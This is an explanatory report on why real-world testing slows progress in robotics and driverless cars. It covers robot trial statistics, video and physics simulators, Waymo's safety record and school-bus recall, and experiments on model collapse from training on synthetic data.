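A developer with enough chips and power can run thousands of software experiments at once, but each robot can do only one trial at a time, in real time. Gemini Robotics is Google DeepMind's series of models for controlling robots, including policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The first report on the series came out in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest model on November 10, 2026, less than four months after Gemini Robotics 2.

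### Why robot trials take so long

After each trial, somebody has to put the objects back. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this took a person about 53 seconds on tasks such as storing a lemon in a drawer. People also put the objects back slightly differently each time, so two laboratories can run the same test and get different results.

Test conditions can change even when the same robot is used throughout. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) lists motor wear, lighting and network delays among the factors that can bias a comparison. Google DeepMind therefore ran the competing models back to back, in random order, on every trial. If it had tested one model in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the effect of a change in lighting could have been mistaken for a difference between the models.

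An untested policy can also swing an arm into a table or a person. *RoboSnap* (2026), which presents a method for building simulated scenes, ended a real-world trial and counted it as a failure if the robot moved unsafely or had a severe collision. Repairing a broken gripper takes longer than restarting a crashed program, which an agent can do in seconds.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Robots sometimes fail by bad luck, so a developer needs many trials to tell a better policy from a luckier one. If two policies have true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each one needs is approximately

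n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good policies will appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At two minutes per trial, this gives:

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Robot time per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 1.2 hours |
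| 80% and 90% | 200 | 7 hours |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 30 hours |
| 80% and 81% | 24,600 | 820 hours |

Large improvements are easy to detect, but a developer who wants to accumulate many small ones needs far more trials. Comparing a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 85% of the time takes a total of 60 hours of robot time. One robot running 40 hours a week could have completed about ten such comparisons between the releases of Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5.

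Testing both policies on the same scenes reduces the number of trials needed. If their results differ on only 15% of the scenes, about 470 trials per policy are enough. Using more robots saves time, since 30 robots could do 30 hours of trials in one hour, as long as they are similar enough for their results to be combined.

Published experiments are often far smaller. *ReSkill* (2026), a system that improves robot skills in simulation, used 10 real trials per task, and *F4R* (2026), which learns from a robot's failures, used 20. If a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%.

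### Trials inside a video model

Google DeepMind has tried replacing the robot and its surroundings with generated video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simulator based on Veo, the company's video generator. The team trained Veo further on robot data so it could predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given series of movements.

A simulated trial starts with an instruction and one image from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy outputs its next movements, and Veo generates the video that should follow, with all four views in one frame to keep them consistent. The policy responds to the new images, Veo continues the video, and this goes on for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

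To check the Veo simulator, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, comparing eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The trials used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with typing errors or in another language. Veo ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones. However, the predictions were too low, so a developer could use them to choose between policies but not to estimate how often a robot will succeed.

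The team also tested five of the policies in unfamiliar conditions. It used an image editor to add objects such as coloured cloths and soft toys to the first image, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background would hurt it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would hurt it most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

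The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy or condition, they identified the others that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest real difference in success rate. The MMRV is the average of these differences across all policies or conditions. If a simulator ranked eight policies correctly except for swapping two whose real success rates were 10 percentage points apart, the MMRV would be (0.1 + 0.1)/8, or 0.025. Veo scored 0.06 on the changed conditions.

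Veo can probably pick out a clearly better policy, but the tests on real robots weren't precise enough to show whether it can detect small improvements, such as a five-point gain in success rate. If each policy tried each of the 80 combinations once, a success rate of 80% on the real robots would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

The videos can also show why a policy fails. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer who sees this can start collecting training data with unfamiliar objects before any robot has tried the task.

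### Looking for unsafe behaviour without a robot

Simulation is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous to run on real robots. Google DeepMind's team generated pairs of images and requests, and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those that contained a hazard, left some ambiguity about how to act safely, and required both the image and the request to resolve the danger. The team then ran its best policy on these scenes in Veo.

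In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had a pair of scissors on it. The team saw the same behaviour when they staged both scenes with real props, so the simulated tests had revealed real faults without putting anyone at risk.

Finding examples of unsafe behaviour is easier than measuring how common it is. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark that uses a physics simulator, compared three policies in simulation and on a real robot. The policies ranked in the same order in both, across all four settings, but the simulator did not predict how often the unsafe behaviour would occur. A developer can therefore use such a simulator to find faults and choose the safer policy, but not to conclude that a policy is safe enough. Showing that dangerous failures are very rare takes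 far more evidence, as the makers of driverless cars have found on public roads.

### Where the video goes wrong

Veo had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object suddenly appeared while the gripper was touching a different one. The eight-second limit also ruled out long tasks, and the team described consistent video of a minute or more as a future milestone.

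Other learned simulators often make robots look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing ones tended to show a task as completed even when the robot's grasp had failed. Its own simulator reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but this error was measured against a physics simulator, not real robots.

A likely cause is that robot training data contains many more successes than failures. *ProWorld* (2026) added failures to its simulator's training data, and the predicted success rate for a policy whose real success rate is 20% fell from about 34% to 27%. The correlation between predicted and real results barely changed, rising from 0.93 to 0.95. A simulator's predictions can therefore correlate closely with real results and still greatly overrate weak policies.

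Having an AI model score the videos saves human time but adds another source of error. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported success or near-success in videos where almost nothing had moved.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation among these simulators, 0.983, for six policies and 540 evaluations. But its simulator received each policy's whole series of actions at the start. That makes the test easier, because later actions can reveal whether earlier ones worked. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup a second time probably missed it the first time. The result also doesn't show that the simulator could replace real trials, since the actions apparently came from recordings of them.

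All of these simulators are earlier AI systems, and their predictions about the physical world come from their training data. A person watching the video will notice a cup that melts, but may not notice that a real cup would have slipped out of the gripper, a mistake that only a real trial can reveal. A simulator that was accurate for last year's policies may also be wrong about a new one that moves faster or holds things differently, so each generation of policies needs some new real trials.

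A good simulator can still reduce the number of real trials needed. If a developer runs each scene both in simulation and on a real robot, and uses the simulated results to correct for easy and hard scenes, the number can fall to as little as 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results on individual trials. With ρ = 0.7, about 460 real trials would give the same precision as 900 without the correction. The correlations above 0.9 that researchers report are between averages over many trials, so ρ could be much lower.

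### A physics simulator and a shared network of robots

The older kind of simulator calculates movement from the laws of physics. It won't make an object appear from nowhere, but somebody has to model every object, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate well. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compared a physics simulator with real robots on 22 combinations of robot and task and found a correlation of 0.97. The simulated scores were off by 0.04 on average and 0.11 at worst. The average error is almost as large as the difference between a policy that scores 80% and one that scores 85%.

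A simulator can favor the worse of two policies if it is more wrong about one than the other. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing robots without a person present, found that an earlier physics simulator was more wrong about some policies than others, and so ranked them differently from the real trials. Friction and motor delays are hard to measure exactly, and an error in friction may affect a policy that grips lightly more than one that grips firmly.

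Simulated trials can also be only a few times faster than real ones. The simulator in *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) completed 128 trials an hour, compared with 40 on the real robot. At those rates, 900 trials take 7 hours instead of 22.5. A developer can save more time by running many copies of the simulator, but each copy needs chips that other experiments could use.

Researchers can also share real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The simplest way to turn these comparisons into a ranking uses the same kind of formula as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with the other policy's ability in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task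 difficulty, because when two policies both fail at a hard task, the result is little evidence about which is better.

They compared seven policies, two at a time, in 612 sessions. To get a reference ranking, they also had the evaluators run the other five policies in each session, for 4,284 trials in total. At two minutes each, that is 143 hours of robot time, or about 20 hours per university. The head-to-head votes came closer to the reference ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the reference ranking used the same tasks as the votes, which gave the votes an advantage over the conventional test.

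In a simulator, a developer can change only the lighting and see the effect, which is hard in RoboArena because every evaluator chooses a different scene. But RoboArena includes kitchens, offices and objects that nobody thought to simulate, so it can expose a simulator's mistakes. NVIDIA uses it to check its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, and reports that the two sets of rankings correlate strongly.

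### People within reach of the robot

Before a new policy reaches RoboArena's universities, a specially trained evaluator watches it attempt a few tasks, ready to step in. The check takes little time for seven policies. But if AI agents produced 100 new policies overnight and each needed ten minutes of supervision, checking them all would take one evaluator about 17 hours.

Safety rules can also slow every trial. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people is that they stop safely when a person comes too close. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in half a second, so a robot that takes that long to stop has to react well before the person is within reach. It can stop for people who are farther away, which causes more interruptions, or move more slowly. If each trial involves one minute of movement,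 halving the robot's speed would add 15 hours to a series of 900 trials.

After every trial, someone has to come within the robot's reach to reset the scene by hand, and the arm has to stay still while they do. Jiang and colleagues built HALTER, a system that lets the robot reset the scene itself. It tracks where the objects are, and a language model plans a series of simple actions, such as opening the drawer and putting the lemon back on its plate. The system restored the scene in 76 of 100 trials and reduced the operator's work from 88 minutes to 24.

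But the robot was slower at this than a person, taking 121 seconds per cycle compared with 53 by hand, so HALTER saves labour but uses more robot time. The robot also needed help about once every four trials, or every eight minutes, so the operator couldn't leave it running unattended overnight. One person could perhaps look after several robots, which would more than make up for the slower resets if the laboratory could afford the extra machines.

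### Agents that run robot experiments

With automatic resets and scoring, AI agents can run the whole experiment. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of up to eight robot stations. People first helped the agents build the resets, the scoring and safety limits that ended a trial if the robot crossed them. The agents then wrote training code, tested it on the robots and shared what worked.

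One task was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. One agent with one robot needed about five hours to master it, and eight agents with eight robots needed about two. This fits Amdahl's law if about 69% of the work can be divided among the robots, in which case even unlimited robots would need about 1.6 hours. The robots stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and larger teams spent more time reading each other's results. Faster language models could shorten this reading and coding, so not all of the delay comes from the physical world.

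The agents' results also show why real trials matter. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents. All three solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movements vary between trials. On another task, inserting pins into holes, the goal was 50 successful trials in a row, with up to eight tries per trial. Even a policy that achieves this could have a true success rate as low as 94%.

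*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs much less robot time. Agents built a rough simulation from a picture of the workspace, invented tasks to practise on and wrote a set of tools for controlling the robot. The agents then got five real trials per task. After each trial, the agent ran the same program in the simulator, corrected the simulator if the outcome differed, and used it to compare possible fixes before the next trial.

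The robots then succeeded in 26 of 30 trials at moving plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes, while the best competing method succeeded in 3. In simulated barcode tasks, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82%, so progress in language models can speed up robotics without any new robot data.

A person still had to reset the scene between the real trials, but the five trials for each task took only about ten minutes. At two minutes per trial, it would take 60 hours to find out whether a later version had improved from 80% to 85%.

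## Waymo: showing that a driverless car is safe

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It has to show that its cars are safe, and show it again whenever it changes their software. A robot arm that fails one time in five gives its developers many failures to count, but fatal car crashes are so rare that a driverless car could be ten times as dangerous as a human driver and still go millions of miles without one.

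### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research institute RAND how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. The benchmark was the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That makes the chance p of a death in any one mile 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without a death (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than human drivers, it must go so far without a death that a car exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

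(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Google's 55 test cars drove 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015.

This is the best case, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even then, passing the test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars.

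Injuries are far more common than deaths, so testing a car's safety on injuries takes much less driving. Against a benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But for deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They would also need other methods, such as simulation, and some uncertainty would remain even then.

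### Waymo's record up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes the human rates from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

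| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo publishes the rates and the reductions. We calculated the counts from those figures, and we calculated the intervals by treating crashes as independent random events (a Poisson distribution), as Waymo does for its own error bars.

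These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would have had. Waymo does benefit from raising the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes between human drivers that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but it does little to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

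Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to make a claim about deaths. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely reach the 95% threshold. If there had been one death, the evidence would be weaker, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have one death or none about 20% of the time. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it includes freeways and country roads.

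Waymo has some indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that Waymo's cars would avoid many fatal human mistakes, but these simulations can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

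### What a software update does to the evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same car. It assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini explains in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has changed both by releasing new software several times a year and expanding into new cities and onto freeways.

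The 271.3 million miles therefore come from many versions of the system. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would leave too few crashes for each version, and it points out that recent miles make up most of the total. Researchers who study older safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, also pool data across versions and even manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the technology has done so far, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how the next release will perform.

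In June, Waymo (2026) put its mileage up to the end of March at more than 220 million, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in three months, or 4 million a week. Waymo began replacing its August 20, 2025 software release on November 5, eleven weeks later. At 4 million miles a week, a release used for eleven weeks would collect 44 million miles. That could easily be enough to show that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, since about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would suffice, but it would provide very little evidence about deaths.

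It is even harder to tell whether a new version is slightly worse than the last one. If λ₀ is the old crash rate and λ₁ the new one, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the change is, by Kalra and Paddock's formula,

n = λ₁ × (2.49/(λ₁ − λ₀))²

Suppose a release raises Waymo's injury-crash rate by 20%, from 0.67 to 0.804 per million miles. Waymo would need about 280 million miles of driving to detect the increase, which would take well over a year at today's pace. It could detect a doubling of the rate in about five weeks. With the 20% increase, the cars would still be much safer than human drivers, but Waymo wouldn't know it had made them worse.

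A larger fleet would reach 275 million miles sooner. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. A fleet that size could drive 275 million miles in about 14 weeks. But the cars would drive those miles after the release, with passengers inside and other people around them.

### Tests before a release

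Developers can find problems earlier by replaying recorded drives. They feed the new software sensor data from a past trip and compare its decisions with the old version's. Both versions get the same situations, so any difference comes from the software, and thousands of computers can replay drives at once. But a recording can't show how other drivers would have responded to the new version's decisions, such as what the driver behind would have done if the car had braked sooner.

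In a simulation, other road users can respond to the car. Waymo uses such simulations to compare its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, which is a harder standard than the average driver. Waymo also has a learned world model that generates what the car's sensors would detect in scenes no car has recorded. Like the video simulators for robot arms, this model is probably least reliable for events that are rare in its training data.

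Tests on a closed course use real cars, brakes and sensors. Staff can move a dummy out from behind a parked van without endangering anyone, but these tests are as slow as trials with robot arms.

The developer then releases the new software in stages, starting with some of the cars. If those cars perform badly, the developer can stop the release before the fault reaches the whole fleet.

Waymo brings the evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Before each release, it checks the new version against acceptance criteria. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a compilation of Waymo's publications, dates the company's first paper on building a credible safety case to 2023. After release, Waymo uses the crash record to check whether this process has been approving safe software.

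The approval process is therefore most of what carries over from one version to the next. If ten earlier versions met the same criteria and all had few crashes, that is a good reason to trust the eleventh, but a much weaker one if the eleventh has a kind of fault the criteria don't cover.

### How Waymo's cars began passing school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to the August software release.

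Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on. The fault came from combining the new prediction method with the existing features. Those features hadn't caused this problem before, and the new method may have looked like an improvement when engineers tested it by itself. Waymo didn't explain in the report why its tests had missed the fault.

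| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has the release |
| September 22 | First known incident |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix early |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
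| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the fix was adequate |

A staged release could easily have missed the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it. According to NHTSA's October notice (2025), the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, it drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair, or 1.5 million miles per citation. If Waymo had first tried the release on 5% of its cars for a week, they would have driven 100,000 miles, with only about a 6% chance of a citation. Waymo's chance of noticing the fault would have been higher because its own monitoring also catches incidents that nobody tickets, but cars meet stopped school buses only at certain hours on school days.

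That monitoring detected the first known incident, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove past the bus. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why such incidents had become more common. NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report. In its notice, the agency wrote that similar incidents had likely happened before, given how far the cars were driving.

The repair took 56 days from the first known incident. Waymo took 38 days to reach the decision to send out the fix, 6 more before the first cars received it, and 12 to roll it out. If AI agents had made the first part ten times faster, the whole repair would have taken about 22 days. Even that may be too optimistic, because the engineers were investigating a rise in incidents that no one could see until cars had passed more buses.

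The fault caused no collisions, so it had no effect on the injury rates in Waymo's safety record, however many miles the cars had driven.

### More incidents after the fix

Waymo believed that the update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In all, the district documented 19 violations by the time of the recall, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

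At least one later failure had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the January incident from video. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles that Waymo didn't operate also passed the bus.

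Replaying old drives through the new software would have revealed this mistake only if the test also included the remote assistant's answer. The system that has to be safe consists of the software, the remote staff and the way the car's questions are presented to them.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. It wrote that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished the software repair. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. The total number of incidents is confidential.

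That makes it hard to judge how well the fix worked. The faulty software was on most of the fleet for only about two months. The period since the fix is much longer, and the cars now drive about twice as far each week, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had made them much rarer. But schools were closed for part of the time since March, so some of the months without citations are only weak evidence that the problem is gone. If Waymo's statement is complete, the problem took about half a year to solve, not 56 days.

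Phil Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, complains in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo had twice promised a fix while the violations continued. He also suspects that there were many more violations in places where school buses have no cameras to record them. Austin's buses have cameras, which may be why so many of the known incidents happened there.

A police official from the Austin school district told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". A Waymo car's software changes only when engineers release a new version, so every car in the fleet has the same fault until then. But one good fix corrects thousands of cars at once.

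### Restricting the cars while engineers work

The official also said that Waymo had refused a request to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo and the district disagreed about the danger. A pause would have cost Waymo some business, but it would have prevented violations during those hours even before anyone understood their cause.

Waymo has used such restrictions for other faults. In 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so this fault, unlike the one with school buses, had probably persisted through many releases and much testing. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo updated its maps and added weather restrictions, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026).

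Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It again had no final fix ready, so it restricted freeway driving, according to a second NHTSA notice (2026).

Waymo can quickly take its cars off certain roads because it doesn't have to prove first that the software can handle the difficult situation there. It needs that proof before the cars can return. AI agents could write a better detector for construction zones in a day, but Waymo would then have to test it against barriers, cones and workers that differ from one site to the next.

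### Objections to Waymo's comparisons

Waymo runs the cars, chooses the benchmarks and publishes the results. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo replies that outsiders can check its numbers. It must report its crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data behind its comparisons, and scientific journals have reviewed its methods. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains very little of the difference. But the study covers less than a tenth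 of Waymo's present mileage and predates its latest software.

Other critics might object that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends using the average because it shows what happens when its cars replace today's traffic, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to welcome the cars, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

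When Waymo analyses a single crash, it compares its car with an attentive human driver. After one of its cars struck a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026, the company said its model estimated that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, significantly faster than its car did. Education Week (2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. This matters because Waymo's model puts the human driver in the "same situation", but a cautious driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

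Differences in mapping, weather or reporting are unlikely to explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether the next release is ready, because the worst known fault of the August 2025 release did not show up in it.

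## Training on the output of earlier models: the model collapse experiments

Robots and driverless cars need real-world trials because nobody can fully simulate their surroundings. Language models learn about the real world through human writing, and the supply of good text has grown much more slowly than the compute for training on it. Developers therefore use earlier models to write some of the training data for later ones. Such synthetic data is now a standard part of training, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026).

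*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a widely reported paper in *Nature*, suggested that training on the output of earlier models could ruin later ones. It described how each generation of models reflects the original data less accurately, a process it called model collapse.

### How rare cases disappear

If one word in a thousand in a text is "heron", a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the next model learns only from a sample without "heron", it will never write the word, so no later generation can learn it either. A word that makes up 10% of the text is practically certain to be in the sample, although its share will be slightly too high or too low.

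Rare cases therefore vanish first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. In late collapse, the output has much less variety and hardly resembles the original. If the samples stay the same size and the process continues for long enough, only one word will be left. The chance that this word is "heron" is one in a thousand, the same as its share of the original text.

How long this takes depends on the amount of data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a theoretical paper from 2024, found that the number of generations until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. A word that occurs ten times in a billion words lasts about as long as one that occurs ten times in a thousand.

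Sampling error, the cause of the missing herons, would disappear if each model could learn from unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish it from two other errors. First, a model may have too little capacity to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers peaks between the two groups, where there are few people. By itself, this error would not grow after the first generation, because the next model can copy a single bell curve exactly. Second, training can fail to find the best model even with enough data and capacity, and this can add new mistakes in every generation.

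### Refitting a bell curve 100 times

Sampling error is enough to reduce variety even if the model and the training are perfect. Draw n numbers from a bell curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Then draw n numbers from the new curve and repeat. The variance of each fitted curve, a measure of its width, is

v = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

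where x̄ is the average of the sample. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so this variance is slightly too small. On average it is (1 − 1/n) times the previous variance. With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

Most runs lose more variance than the average, because a few runs in which the variance grows raise the average. The median run ends at about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100%. The median still falls to about 36% after 100 generations because gains and losses multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. Shumailov and colleagues used the n − 1 version in their theorem, which proves that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1.

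With a million numbers per generation, however, the expected loss after 100 generations would be only 0.01%. Language models train on far more data than that, and no developer is close to its hundredth generation. The bell curve example explains why variety shrinks, but it doesn't show that later models will lose much of it in practice.

### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, divided into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then generated a 64-token continuation for every block, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation. The researchers ran the experiment five times.

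They measured the models' perplexity on human-written text. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after training on the real articles. Later generations, trained only on synthetic text, did worse. The paper gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined an earlier version of the paper and described a rise that levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity.

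The generated text also got worse. The first model continued a passage about church towers with a somewhat muddled paragraph about architecture. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the team penalised repetition, the models avoided repeating themselves, but perplexity doubled.

This experiment was a harsh test because the models wrote their continuations with beam search, which searches for highly probable text and so leaves out rare wording even before sampling error does. The team also discarded the real articles after the first generation. In a second version, they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly.

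### Adding synthetic data without deleting the old data

A company that trains a new model still has the text it used for the last one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained either on this dataset alone or on all the datasets so far.

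The table gives each model's loss on stories it hadn't seen, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, less random output | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
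| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the data made every model worse, and they worsened much faster when they chose their words less randomly. Accumulating data made every model slightly better. The larger amount of data doesn't explain this difference. When the team replaced the original stories but let the synthetic dataset grow just as large, GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

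But synthetic stories weren't necessarily the best use of compute. With only a fifth of the original stories, GPT-2's loss was 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, while training on the real stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the theory for linear regression, which fits an output as a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of data points added in each generation and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. The first model's expected error is then

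E = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × E, as earlier researchers had shown. If the data accumulates, the error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

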